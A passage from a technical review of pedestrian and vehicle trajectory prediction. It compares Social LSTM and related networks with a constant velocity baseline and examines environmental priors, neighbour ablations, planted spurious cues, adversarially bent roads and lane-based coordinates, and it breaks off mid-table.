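Most of the gap between the plain LSTM and the constant velocity model comes from the Hotel scene. Without it, the LSTM's error averages 0.51 metres and the constant velocity model's averages 0.42. On Hotel, the LSTM's FDE was 6.07 metres, about the distance someone walking at 1.25 metres per second covers in 4.8 seconds. People in Hotel move less than that, so predicting that everyone would stand still would probably have been more accurate. The network must have predicted a lot of movement in the wrong direction.

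These errors are hard to compare with those in other papers because Schöller and colleagues kept test cases with as few as two future positions, and short forecasts have smaller errors. All the models they ran themselves were scored this way, but SR-LSTM may be at a disadvantage if its original test used only full 12-step forecasts.

### The same walk in another place and direction

Schöller and colleagues attribute the failure on Hotel to an environmental prior, meaning movement patterns that a network learns from its training scenes even without a map. Social LSTM can learn such patterns through the embedding $\phi(x_i^t, y_i^t; W_e)$, which takes absolute coordinates.

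The table shows one walk in three versions.

| Walk | Positions (m) | Displacement per step (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (2.0, 3.0), (2.5, 3.0), (3.0, 3.0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Shifted by 50 m | (52.0, 3.0), (52.5, 3.0), (53.0, 3.0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Shifted, then turned by 90 degrees | (52.0, 3.0), (52.0, 3.5), (52.0, 4.0) | (0, 0.5) |

Suppose one of the 64 embedding numbers equals $\max(0, x-3)$, and people in the training scene turn towards a doorway once they pass $x = 3$. Training can then link this number to a turn. The number is zero throughout the original walk, but 49, 49.5 and 50 during the shifted one. If the training scene ended at $x = 15$, the number never exceeded 12 during training. Values near 50 can push the LSTM's gates to 0 or 1, where a half-metre difference between steps hardly changes them.

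The output can also fail, because Social LSTM predicts an absolute position. The mean $\mu_x$ is a weighted sum of 128 numbers between −1 and 1, so, ignoring any constant term, it can't exceed the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training on a scene 15 metres wide doesn't require that sum to reach 53, so the model may be unable to output the right answer.

Relative coordinates remove this failure. If the network takes displacements as input and predicts displacements, the original and shifted walks are the same input and get the same forecast. Social LSTM's pooling assigns neighbours to cells by their offset from the person, so a shift leaves each neighbour in the same cell. But the hidden states in those cells can still change, because they come from LSTMs that take absolute coordinates as input.

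Turning the walk creates a different problem because it changes the displacement from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). Suppose nearly everyone in the training scenes walked horizontally, and most vertical movements were brief sidesteps. A network might learn to repeat 100% of the last horizontal displacement but only 60% of the last vertical one. It would correctly predict that the original walker covers 6 metres in twelve steps. For the turned walker, it would predict steps of 0.30 metres, then 0.18 and so on, for a total of about 0.75 metres, which is 5.25 metres short of the true endpoint.

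Randomly rotating the training tracks removes the reason to treat the axes differently. The constant velocity model needs neither remedy, because its forecast moves or turns by exactly the same amount as its input track.

### Testing the two remedies

Schöller and colleagues trained the feed-forward network and RED in three ways: with absolute positions, with displacements, and with displacements plus rotation. They drew the rotation angles from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 180 degrees, which makes all directions almost equally likely. They rotated each training example once without enlarging the training set, so the gain from rotation can't come from extra examples. They measured error as ADE and FDE, in metres.

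| Network and test | Absolute positions | Displacements | Displacements and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward, Hotel | 1.59 / 3.12 | 0.45 / 0.95 | 0.30 / 0.55 |
| Feed-forward, average | 0.74 / 1.48 | 0.44 / 0.93 | 0.42 / 0.87 |
| RED, Hotel | 1.59 / 2.80 | 0.45 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.56 |
| RED, average | 0.79 / 1.49 | 0.44 / 0.92 | 0.41 / 0.86 |

The two networks have identical ADEs on Hotel in all three versions, but their FDEs differ. One row may contain a copying error, though the FDEs show the same pattern.

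Most of the improvement on Hotel came from displacements, and adding rotation cut the remaining ADE by a third. In the other four scenes, the feed-forward network's average ADE fell from 0.53 to 0.44 metres with displacements and was about 0.45 when rotation was added. Its whole gain from rotation therefore came from Hotel, where the walking direction is unusual. This agrees with the explanation and with the mixed effect of rotation that Zhang and colleagues found with a plain LSTM.

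Some of the gain from displacement inputs may come from an easier task rather than from the loss of location-specific patterns. All these networks output displacements, so they can simply copy the latest input displacement, whereas with absolute positions they first have to learn to subtract one position from another. Rotation doesn't simplify the task in this way, so its effect, though smaller, is cleaner evidence of a learned prior.

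Even with both remedies, neither network beat the constant velocity model's average ADE of 0.39 metres. Removing the priors made the networks competitive, but what they learned beyond the latest displacement didn't lower their average error.

### Shorter histories

The constant velocity model ignores six of the eight observed positions. To test whether the networks needed them, Schöller and colleagues retrained both with shorter and shorter histories, using displacements and rotation throughout. With only the latest displacement, the average ADE was 0.41 metres for the feed-forward network and 0.40 for RED, each 0.01 lower than with the full history. Intermediate history lengths gave about the same errors.

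Older displacements add little because they are so similar to the latest one. Correlations between time steps ranged from 0.91 to 1.0, and in the networks with the full history, the latest displacement had by far the most influence on the forecast.

Schöller and colleagues conclude that a long history isn't predictive of pedestrian motion. The result supports this for clean, hand-marked tracks that are mostly straight. If the latest position is wrong by 10 centimetres, the older ones could help a network correct it, but this experiment contained no such errors.

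### Neighbours withheld and supplied

For the last comparison, Schöller and colleagues trained both networks separately without neighbours, with the past tracks of the 12 nearest neighbours, and with those neighbours' true future positions. They included the true future positions, which no real predictor could have, to test whether better knowledge of the neighbours would help. The table gives the average ADE and FDE in metres.

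| Network | No neighbours | Neighbours' past | Neighbours' true future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 0.42 / 0.87 | 0.47 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.86 |
| RED | 0.41 / 0.86 | 0.45 / 0.93 | 0.44 / 0.90 |

Adding the neighbours' past tracks made the forecasts worse, and even adding their true future tracks barely helped. Schöller and colleagues conclude that interactions are either too hard to predict or too weak to affect the average error much.

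The result with true futures also points to a weakness in the networks. ETH and UCY include couples and groups, and when two friends walk side by side, the future path of one nearly determines that of the other. A network that used this information well should have improved noticeably. In the feed-forward network's input, the companion's path was among 288 extra numbers, compared with 14 for the person's own displacements. The neighbours were also sorted by distance, so a companion could be first in the list in one case and second in the next.

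This failure doesn't necessarily apply to Social LSTM, because social pooling sorts neighbours by location. In Kothari and colleagues' tests, pooling lowered the error by 12% in cases chosen because they involved interaction.

### How much trained models use their neighbours

Retraining shows whether an input helps a network to learn. Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *You Mostly Walk Alone*, instead took finished models and measured how much each input contributed to their accuracy. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors:

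$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\left[\nu(P_{\pi,i} \cup \{i\}) - \nu(P_{\pi,i})\right].$$

The sum covers all $n!$ orders $\pi$ in which the $n$ inputs can be added one at a time. $P_{\pi,i}$ is the set of inputs added before input $i$, and $\nu$ is the model's performance with a given set of inputs. The formula therefore averages the effect of adding input $i$ over all orders.

Suppose a model has two inputs, a person's past track and one neighbour. Its error is 3.0 metres with neither, 0.5 with the track alone, 2.8 with the neighbour alone and 0.4 with both. The neighbour lowers the error by 0.2 metres without the track and by 0.1 with it, so its contribution is the average, 0.15 metres. The track lowers the error by 2.5 metres without the neighbour and by 2.4 with it, so its contribution is 2.45 metres. The two contributions add up to the full reduction of 2.6 metres.

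Makansi and colleagues removed a neighbour by cutting its connection to the predicted agent. To remove a past track, they replaced it with that of someone standing still. For each case, they recorded only the contribution of the most useful neighbour. This made them more likely to find an influence, but the contribution was still close to zero on three common datasets: ETH/UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset of campus traffic, and the nuScenes driving scenes. A random agent inserted into the scene contributed almost as much as a real neighbour.

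The result was different for basketball. The table shows the minADE and minFDE errors of two models with and without the other agents. Trajectron++ encodes each agent's history with an LSTM, and Trajectron++Edge is a variant by Makansi and colleagues with stronger encoders for histories and interactions. Units differ between datasets, so errors should be compared only within a column.

| Model | ETH and UCY | nuScenes | Basketball |
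|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 4.86 / 5.31 |
| Without neighbours | 0.31 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.77 | 6.62 / 8.98 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.30 / 0.49 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 4.78 / 5.22 |
| Without neighbours | 0.30 / 0.50 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 7.49 / 11.18 |

Trajectron++ hardly used neighbours on pavements and roads, but removing them in basketball raised its minFDE by 69%. The architecture can therefore learn interactions when doing so improves its predictions on the training data, which counts against the view that interactions are too complex for neural networks. *Who Walks With You Matters* (2024) reports a similar pattern for another model. Among its plotted examples, the feature for social surroundings contributes most in an NBA basketball scene.

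Deleting every player but one creates a situation absent from the training data, which could exaggerate the effect in basketball. Makansi and colleagues partly addressed this by replacing players with random ones from other games, and reached the same conclusions.

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) took driving scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and deleted only the agents that shouldn't influence the self-driving car. Five people labelled each scene, and an agent counted as relevant if any of them thought it could influence the car. On average, 13% of agents were relevant. Removing all the others changed the minADE of the car's forecast by 0.07 to 0.23 metres per scene, or 25% to 38% of the original error, depending on the model. The error of MultiPath++, an LSTM-based design and one of the three tested, barely changed in most scenes but changed by more than a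 metre in a few.

This result is compatible with the finding that neighbours contribute almost nothing, because the two studies measured different things. Makansi and colleagues measured the average gain in accuracy, in which improvements and deteriorations cancel out. Roelofs and colleagues averaged the size of the change in each scene, regardless of direction. If deleting parked cars lowers the error by 0.2 metres in one scene and raises it by 0.2 metres in another, the average gain is zero, but the average change is 0.2 metres. A model's predictions can therefore depend on neighbouring agents without being more accurate on average. This dependence is a risk in a new place, where the irrelevant agents will be arranged differently.

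*Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) found a larger benefit. Adding other pedestrians to a model that used only trajectories lowered its average error from 1.35 to 1.02 and its final error from 2.94 to 2.03. The data came from JTA, a dataset made with a video game. Game characters follow programmed rules, which may be easier to learn than the behaviour of real people.

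### Denser crowds

One objection to Schöller and colleagues is that ETH and UCY are too sparse for interactions to matter, since even their busiest scene has only about 0.4 people per square metre. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, tested this with Social LSTM. They added laboratory recordings from Jülich, in which two streams of people walked towards each other through a corridor 4 metres wide. The average density in these experiments ranged from 0.38 to 3.0 people per square metre.

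Social LSTM was slightly more accurate than a plain LSTM in the sparse scenes. In the dense scenes, where interactions surely matter more, it was less accurate and predicted more collisions than the plain LSTM, and its error tended to grow with density. Part of the reason may be that social pooling sums the hidden states of people in the same grid cell. At 3 people per square metre, a cell 1 metre wide combines three hidden states on average.

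The constant velocity model did much worse in this study than in the one by Schöller and colleagues. In the sparse scenes, its error for 4.8-second forecasts was nearly double that of the other methods. The data split could explain much of the difference. Korbmacher and colleagues held back 15% of their data for testing instead of leaving out whole scenes, so the networks could learn local habits that were still valid in the test. An environmental prior improves predictions where the network learned it but makes them worse elsewhere. The studies also differ in other ways, including the length of the observed track, so this comparison isn't a controlled test.

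The training loss also affects how well a network uses its neighbours. Korbmacher and colleagues added a penalty based on time to collision, the time until two people would touch if both kept their current velocity. For two people 4 metres apart who approach each other at a combined 2.5 metres per second, each with a radius of 0.2 metres, it is $(4 - 0.4)/2.5 = 1.44$ seconds. The new loss was

$$L_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_i(t)-\hat{x}_i(t)\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{t=1}^{T} f\left(\min_{j\neq i}\tau_{ij}\right),$$

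where $\tau_{ij}$ is the time to collision, $f$ is close to 1 for imminent collisions and falls towards 0 for distant ones, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With this loss, Social LSTM produced half as many collisions in the sparse scenes without a higher ADE. In the dense scenes, collisions fell by 20% and the ADE fell too.

In *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction*, Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried (2025) developed this idea on crowds recorded at the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon. A fixed radius of 0.2 metres counts false collisions in a packed crowd, where people's centres are often less than 0.4 metres apart. Alia and colleagues therefore estimated the radius from the spacing of people in each scene. Across four density levels and a mixed set, their loss lowered the ADE by 5% on average and the collision rate by up to 31%.

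Both studies kept Social LSTM's design but changed its training loss, so the original loss causes part of the model's difficulty with neighbouring pedestrians. Neither study tested whether the improvement carries over to crowds in other locations.

### A misleading cue planted in training

Real scenes differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell which habit misled a network. Liu, Cadei and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting*, planted a known one. They tested STGAT, which reads tracks with LSTMs and combines neighbours with attention, and gave it a third input besides the two coordinates. This input stood for the level of measurement noise, and they tied it to changes in velocity:

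$$\gamma_t = (\dot{x}_{t+8}-\dot{x}_t)^2 + (\dot{y}_{t+8}-\dot{y}_t)^2, \qquad \sigma_t = \alpha(\gamma_t+1).$$

The dots mark displacements per step, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the cue. For someone walking straight at a constant speed, $\gamma_t$ is 0 and the cue equals $\alpha$. If she walks at 0.5 metres per step and makes a right-angle turn within the eight steps, $\gamma_t$ is $0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5$ and the cue is $1.5\alpha$. The cue is realistic because people in a crowd turn and disappear behind each other more often. A network could learn to predict turns from poor measurements, then fail when someone installs a better sensor.

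Liu and colleagues used strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the four training scenes and up to 64 in the test scene, ETH, without changing the positions. At a strength of 64, the ADE rose to about 3.0 metres, roughly three times its level within the training range, and the model predicted that walkers would abruptly slow down.

Shirahmad Gale Bagi, Schulte and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Generative Causal Representation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Motion Forecasting* and published exact figures. The table gives the ADE in metres at four strengths of the cue. Only a strength of 8 occurred in training.

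| Training method | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 | 2.15 | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| Invariance penalty, weight 3 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.27 |
| Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues' method | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Liu and colleagues proposed the invariance penalty as a remedy. Ordinary training merges all scenes and minimises the average loss, whereas the penalty keeps the scenes separate and favours features for which the same final part of the network works best in every scene. A cue whose meaning changes from scene to scene can't satisfy this condition, so the network learns to rely on it less. Shirahmad Gale Bagi and colleagues instead separate features common to all scenes from those specific to one, and also train the model to reconstruct the observed track. Their model's errors don't change with the strength of the cue, which suggests that the model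 ignores it. Both methods had higher errors than ordinary training at a strength of 8, where the cue was still reliable.

The experiment shows that altering one input can ruin a forecast even when every position is correct, but it shows less clearly that a misleading association caused the damage. At test time, a larger cue still meant a sharper change of velocity, and only the scale had changed. For a straight walk, the network received the number 64 after seeing at most 8 in training, and a value outside the training range can disrupt a network's predictions whatever it represents. The network was also unusually likely to rely on this cue. According to the formula, the cue compares the present velocity with the velocity eight steps later, so its last observed values contain information about the future that no real sensor could provide.

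Liu and colleagues also tested the penalty without a planted cue, training on the other four scenes and testing on Hotel. STGAT's ADE fell from 0.54 to 0.46 metres, so the method may also help with natural differences between scenes. The reduced error is still well above the 0.27 metres that Schöller and colleagues measured for the constant velocity model on Hotel, although the two studies may have prepared the data differently.

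In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the minimum distance people keep from each other, which does affect how they move. They trained a feed-forward network on simulated walkers who stayed at least 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 metres apart. Its ADE was 0.11 metres for those distances and for a new distance within their range, 0.4 metres. The error grew beyond that range, to 0.19 metres for a distance of 0.6 metres and 0.31 metres for 0.8 metres.

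### What ablation can show about cause

In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a model or its input and measure the effect. If only the input coordinates differ, and the result holds over repeated training runs, the change in coordinates caused the change in error. This is a finding about the network and doesn't by itself explain why people move as they do.

Suppose two strangers at a tram stop start walking when the tram arrives. One stranger's track helps to predict the other's, so removing it raises the error, although neither influences the other. Makansi and colleagues note that a contribution near zero can also mislead, because the model may have failed to learn a real influence. They say a contribution can be read as causal only if influences take time to act, no hidden common cause exists and the model makes the best possible use of its inputs. The tram example violates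 the second condition, and no one can be sure that a trained network meets the third.

The size of an effect also depends on the architecture. With the same absolute positions as input, the feed-forward network had an ADE of 1.59 metres on Hotel, while the plain LSTM had an ADE of 2.91 metres. Schöller and colleagues suspect that the LSTM's errors accumulated because it feeds its predictions back in as input, unlike the feed-forward network. On basketball data, removing the other players raised the minADE of Trajectron++ by 36% and that of its Edge variant by 57%, so two versions of one model can differ in how much they rely on neighbours.

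The original Social LSTM takes absolute coordinates as input and feeds its predictions back in, the features that did worst in these tests. Its re-run ADE of 0.79 metres on Hotel, twice that of linear extrapolation, fits this explanation. The original paper's very low error on the same scene doesn't, unless the code prepared the coordinates in a way the paper doesn't describe. In the TrajNet++ version, which takes velocities as input, only the problem with direction remains. Neither Schöller and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared absolute, relative and rotated inputs on Social LSTM itself, so the size of each effect in that model remains unknown.

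## Tests on new road layouts and in other cities

Vehicles follow roads more closely than pedestrians follow pavements, so a new layout can change vehicles' paths far more than pedestrians'. Few researchers have tested Social LSTM or closely related models on new road layouts. Most of the evidence comes from predictors that take a map as input.

### Recurrent pooling on other highways

In *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios*, Anderson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2021) trained Social LSTM on one NGSIM highway, I-80, and tested it on the other, US-101, then did the reverse. They also trained it on three of the six German highways in highD, a drone-recorded dataset of over 110,000 vehicles near Cologne, and tested it on the other three. The models received 3 seconds of each trajectory and predicted the next 5.

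The researchers drew 100 forecasts per vehicle from each network and averaged their errors instead of keeping only the best forecast. A second score, the quantile distance error, is the distance from the true position within which the nearest 20% of the forecasts fall. The table gives the average over the five seconds, then the error at the end, in metres. The last column is for Anderson and colleagues' own hand-written model, in which drivers keep their distance from the car ahead or change lanes.

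| Test and score | Constant velocity | Social LSTM | Social GAN | Hand-written model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM, average distance | 3.56 / 6.90 | 4.10 / 7.86 | 2.85 / 5.39 | 3.14 / 6.18 |
| NGSIM, nearest 20% | 1.99 / 3.86 | 1.70 / 3.23 | 1.82 / 3.20 | 1.75 / 3.42 |
| highD, average distance | 2.56 / 5.04 | 2.42 / 4.87 | 3.03 / 5.89 | 1.51 / 3.16 |
| highD, nearest 20% | 1.20 / 2.37 | 1.31 / 2.61 | 2.11 / 3.89 | 0.99 / 2.08 |

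On NGSIM, Social LSTM's average error was 15% higher than the constant velocity model's, but its nearest forecasts were closer to the true path. Its forecasts must have spread widely, with some near the true path and others far away. On highD, Social LSTM had a slightly lower average error, but its nearest forecasts were slightly farther from the true path. Training on one set of highways therefore gave Social LSTM no consistent advantage over the constant velocity model on another.

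Anderson and colleagues don't report how the same network performs on the highway it trained on, so their results don't show how much accuracy it lost by moving to another highway. Deo and Trivedi's results allow a rough comparison, because their test vehicles came from the same two NGSIM highways as their training vehicles. Their version of social pooling had an RMSE 32% below the constant velocity model's at five seconds. In Anderson and colleagues' test on the other highway, Social LSTM's RMSE was 14% above the constant velocity model's. Much of social pooling's advantage may therefore have been specific to the training highways, but the two versions also differ in their grids, sampling rates and scoring methods.

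*How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) tested convolutional social pooling, the version that slides one set of weights across the grid, on drone video of drivers changing lanes near a crash. The researchers measured the trained model's error before and after moving it to two new sites, one with more complex traffic and one in another city. The largest increase they highlight is in the ADE for five-second forecasts, which rose 14.2%, from 0.803 to 0.917 metres. The error of their own model rose by less than 10%. Every site used drone video, so a change of instrument is unlikely to explain the increases, but the test covers only one type of manoeuvre.

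Tests that move either model from NGSIM to highD, or from a highway to an urban junction, are harder to find. Their results would also need careful interpretation because the datasets differ in difficulty. *Goal-based Neural Physics Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Model* (2024) lists Social LSTM's RMSE one second ahead as 0.65 metres on NGSIM and 0.22 metres on highD, and suggests that highD is easier because its roads have fewer lanes and lane changes cover shorter distances. If a network trained on NGSIM had an error of 0.40 metres on highD, it would seem to have improved with the move, even though its error would be nearly twice that of a network trained on highD.

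### Bending the road ahead

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere*, avoided this problem by altering the roads in recorded scenes. They started from Argoverse 1, with its three-second forecasts. They turned each scene so that the vehicle heads along the x axis, then moved every point of the map sideways:

$$\tilde{s} = (s_x,\; s_y + f(s_x - b)).$$

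Here $s_x$ is the point's distance ahead, $s_y$ is its sideways position and $b$ is 5 metres. The function $f$ is zero for negative inputs, so the first 5 metres of road ahead of the vehicle stay as they were. The same formula moves the other vehicles, so a car further ahead follows the new bend. There are three versions of $f$:

- The smooth turn is $\alpha_2 x^{\alpha_3}$ for the first $\alpha_1$ metres, followed by a straight road at the slope reached by then.
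- The double turn adds an equal and opposite turn further on, so the road shifts sideways and then resumes its old direction.
- The ripple road swings from side to side as a cosine wave.

One of the paper's illustrations is a smooth turn with $\alpha_1 = 10$, $\alpha_2 = 0.002$ and $\alpha_3 = 3$. The road has moved sideways by 0.25 metres at 5 metres into the turn, 2 metres at 10 metres, and 8 metres at 20 metres. The new road runs at 31 degrees to the old one.

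A formula like this can produce a bend that no car could take at its recorded speed. Bahari and colleagues therefore calculated the highest speed at which tyres can hold the road,

$$v_{max} = \sqrt{\mu g R},$$

where $R$ is the radius at the sharpest point, $g$ is gravity and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient, set to 0.7. If the observed track was faster than this, they slowed it down. The turn in the example has a smallest radius of about 12.7 metres, so the limit is 9.3 metres per second, or 34 km/h.

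For each scene and each predictor, a program tried 60 alterations and kept the one that put the largest share of predicted positions off the road.

### Which predictors left the road

Bahari and colleagues tested three neural predictors that all take the road as input. WIMP and DATF process vehicle tracks with recurrent networks, while LaneGCN uses convolutions for the tracks and a graph of connected lane points for the map. None of them has Social LSTM's grid of summed hidden states. As a check, the researchers added a hand-written controller that steers a simulated car along the centre of the lane.

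The table gives the percentage of scenes in which at least one predicted position was off the road. The last column gives the percentage of all predicted positions that were off the road after the full search.

| Model | Original scenes | Smooth turn | Double turn | Ripple road | Worst of all types | Positions off the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2 | 77 | 76 | 80 | 82 | 43 |
| WIMP | 1 | 46 | 50 | 58 | 63 | 22 |
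| LaneGCN | 1 | 40 | 60 | 62 | 66 | 23 |
| Lane-following controller | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The paths predicted by all three models almost never left the original roads, and map errors caused over 90% of the few exceptions. After the alterations, each model failed in more than 60% of scenes. When Bahari and colleagues removed trivial scenes, such as those with a stationary vehicle, the failure rates rose to 99% for DATF, 82% for WIMP and 81% for LaneGCN.

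WIMP and DATF produce several forecasts without probabilities, so the researchers scored the one closest to the true path. For LaneGCN, they scored the most probable forecast.

The failures often carried over from one model to another. Scenes altered to make LaneGCN predict off-road paths also made WIMP do so in 61% of cases and DATF in 82%. Scenes altered for DATF had this effect on LaneGCN in only 44% of cases, perhaps because DATF fails more easily and its scenes needed less extreme bends.

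These percentages describe the worst of many alterations, so they are not the chance of failure on an ordinary new road. The results by severity are a better guide. At the mildest setting, LaneGCN's predictions left the road in 8% of scenes. With the length and exponent of the example turn, this setting gives a radius of about 51 metres and changes the road's direction by 6 degrees. At the most severe setting, the rate was 66%, and the same turn has a radius of about 10 metres and changes the direction by 42 degrees.

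### Why the unchanged track matters

When a car drives along a straight lane, a network that uses the map and a network that only extends the car's past track both predict that it will continue straight, so the training loss doesn't distinguish them. Recorded bends often don't distinguish them either, because a car one second into a bend has already begun to turn, and the network can continue the curve without using the map.

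Bahari and colleagues started the bend 5 metres ahead of the vehicle, so that the observed track is still straight and the turn is visible mainly on the map. At 9.3 metres per second, a straight extrapolation covers 28 metres in three seconds. On the example turn, it ends 9.8 metres to the side of the lane centre.

The researchers offer this explanation as speculation, based on looking at the training data, where most tracks already contained enough information to predict the future path. Retraining supports it, because the same architecture stayed on the road more often once its training data included bends that couldn't be predicted from the track. The network could use the map, but its original training rarely required it.

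Social LSTM takes no map as input, so its only evidence of the bend would be a neighbour further ahead that was already turning. In light traffic, without such a neighbour, it would have no information about the bend.

Bahari and colleagues also saw more failures on left turns than on right turns, and suggest that an imbalance in the dataset could be the cause. If so, vehicle models learn this bias from their training data much as pedestrian networks learn environmental priors.

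### Would a real driver have slowed down earlier?

One objection is that the altered scenes show a car approaching a tight bend at a steady speed, whereas a driver who saw the bend would brake before reaching it. The braking would appear in the observed track and give the predictor a sign of the bend ahead.

Bahari and colleagues partly addressed this by limiting the cars' speed. Among cars that were originally too fast for their bend, LaneGCN's forecasts left the road in 92% of scenes at the recorded speed and 85% at the reduced speed. The controller left the road in 3% and 1%, respectively. Since a car at the reduced speed could nearly always follow the road, physical limits don't explain LaneGCN's off-road forecasts.

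But drivers don't normally corner at the limit of their tyres' grip. A driver who accepts a sideways acceleration of 3 metres per second squared would take the example turn at about 6.2 metres per second instead of 9.3. The sharpest point is 13.6 metres ahead of the last observed position, so the driver could still slow to that speed in time by braking gently, at about 1.8 metres per second squared. Even a careful driver's observed track may therefore show no braking, although many drivers would start sooner.

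The objection therefore casts more doubt on the percentages than on the diagnosis that the predictors ignore the map. When drivers brake early, a predictor that ignores the map will do better in real traffic than in these scenes. Bahari and colleagues scaled down the whole observed track but didn't test gradual braking, so their results don't show how much warning braking gives a predictor.

### The search for matching real roads

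To check whether roads like the altered ones exist in the real world, Bahari and colleagues took 20,000 random squares of 200 by 200 metres from OpenStreetMap, a public map, for each of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico. They used LaneGCN's map encoder to represent each square as 128 numbers. For each altered scene, they retrieved the ten real squares whose numbers were most similar to the scene's and ran the predictor on them.

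They found failures in all four places, including one on South Street in New York. They also show real roads where the predictor succeeded, but they don't report a failure rate, so the search proves that the predictor fails in some real places without showing how common those places are. The search also used the similarity measure of LaneGCN, the network being tested, so two roads that LaneGCN confuses would count as a match even if a driver would find them quite different.

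### Retraining on bent roads

Bahari and colleagues then trained LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of original and altered scenes. The table gives the percentage of scenes with an off-road prediction at five levels of severity.

| Training | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenes only | 8 | 35 | 49 | 58 | 66 |
| With altered scenes added | 7 | 21 | 30 | 38 | 46 |

At the highest severity, the share of scenes with off-road predictions fell by 30%, and the share of predicted positions that were off the road fell by about 40%, from 23% to 14%. The ADE and FDE on the original roads stayed at 1.35 and 2.98 metres. But the test bends came from the same three formulas as the new training bends, so the test did not measure whether the network would also cope better with a roundabout or an unusual junction. The researchers also tried a fourth type of alteration, lane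 merges, on the original predictor, and it caused off-road predictions in 14% of scenes.

Later papers repeat the test on newer models. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) tried to prevent the failures with extra training losses that penalise leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and making forecasts with too little variety. It tested two Transformer predictors, Autobots and Wayformer, and averaged an off-road measure (lower is better) over all bends instead of using only the worst result.

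| Model and dataset | Original roads | Bent roads | Original roads, extra losses | Bent roads, extra losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobots, nuScenes | 1.93 | 4.69 | 1.01 | 3.09 |
| Autobots, Argoverse 2 | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Wayformer, nuScenes | 2.73 | 8.89 | 1.67 | 6.93 |
| Wayformer, Argoverse 2 | 0.68 | 4.16 | 0.44 | 3.53 |

The extra losses lowered every value, but bending the road still multiplied the measure by 3 to 8, a larger factor in all four rows than without the extra losses. The networks got better at staying on roads in general, but bends remained about as much of a particular difficulty as before. For Wayformer on Argoverse 2, the off-road penalty alone gave a value of 1.69 on bent roads, much better than all the losses together.

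Using the road's boundaries to guide forecasts had a far stronger effect. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) applied each type of bend 18 times, at varying strengths, to 100 scenes from Argoverse 2. Of the trajectories predicted by HPTR, another Transformer, 66% left the road at some point, compared with 1.0% for the boundary-guided model. HPTR's figure is not directly comparable with LaneGCN's identical one, because it counts trajectories over all the bends, while LaneGCN's counts scenes at their worst bend.

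### Coordinates that follow the lane

Another remedy is to switch to lane-based (Frenet) coordinates, where $s$ is the distance travelled along the centreline of the lane and $d$ is the sideways distance from that line. A car that keeps to the centre of its lane always has $d = 0$, however much the road bends.

The table compares the ordinary and lane-based positions of a hypothetical car driving at 10 metres per second along the centre of a bend with a radius of 40 metres.

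| Time (s) | Ordinary coordinates (m) | Lane-based coordinates (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (9.9, 1.2) | (10, 0) |
| 2 | (19.2, 4.9) | (20, 0) |
| 3 | (27.3, 10.7) | (30, 0) |

The last column would be the same on a straight road, so even the constant velocity model can predict it. A program then converts the forecast back to ordinary coordinates by measuring 30 metres along the centreline. In ordinary coordinates, a straight extrapolation from the start of the bend would be 11 metres off after three seconds. Because the conversion uses the map, the network no longer has to learn the shape of a bend.

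In 2023, researchers added a conversion of this kind around two existing predictors without changing either architecture. The off-road rate in challenging scenes fell by more than 90%, with no loss of average performance.

The method depends on choosing the right centreline. *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023) gives every candidate line two scores. The first is 1 divided by the average distance between the line and the observed track, so a line 0.5 metres away scores 2 and a line 4 metres away scores 0.25. The second is calculated the same way after sliding the line sideways to the vehicle's current position, so that it compares shapes instead of distances. The line with the highest total becomes the reference.

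At a fork, the track may fit both branches equally well until the car turns. If the program picks the straight branch and the car takes the bend, the lane-based coordinates are the same as ordinary ones and don't help the network. Pedestrians on a square have no centreline, so this remedy doesn't extend to the scenes for which Alahi and colleagues designed Social LSTM. Deo and Trivedi's grid, whose long axis follows the highway, is a simpler form of the same idea.

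### A split of Argoverse by road shape

Ye and colleagues also built a test that changes the road layout but keeps most other conditions the same. They described each Argoverse 1 scene with 21 features, such as lane angle, compressed these to two numbers, and used a clustering program to sort the scenes into ten groups. Seven groups supplied 143,202 scenes for training and 35,800 for testing on familiar layouts. The other three supplied 66,412 scenes with unfamiliar layouts.

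The table gives the minADE over six forecasts, in metres. The nearest-neighbour method looks up similar recorded tracks, the LSTM is a plain encoder and decoder with map information, and HiVT is a Transformer.

| Model | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Familiar, lane-based | Unfamiliar, lane-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.63 | 1.97 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
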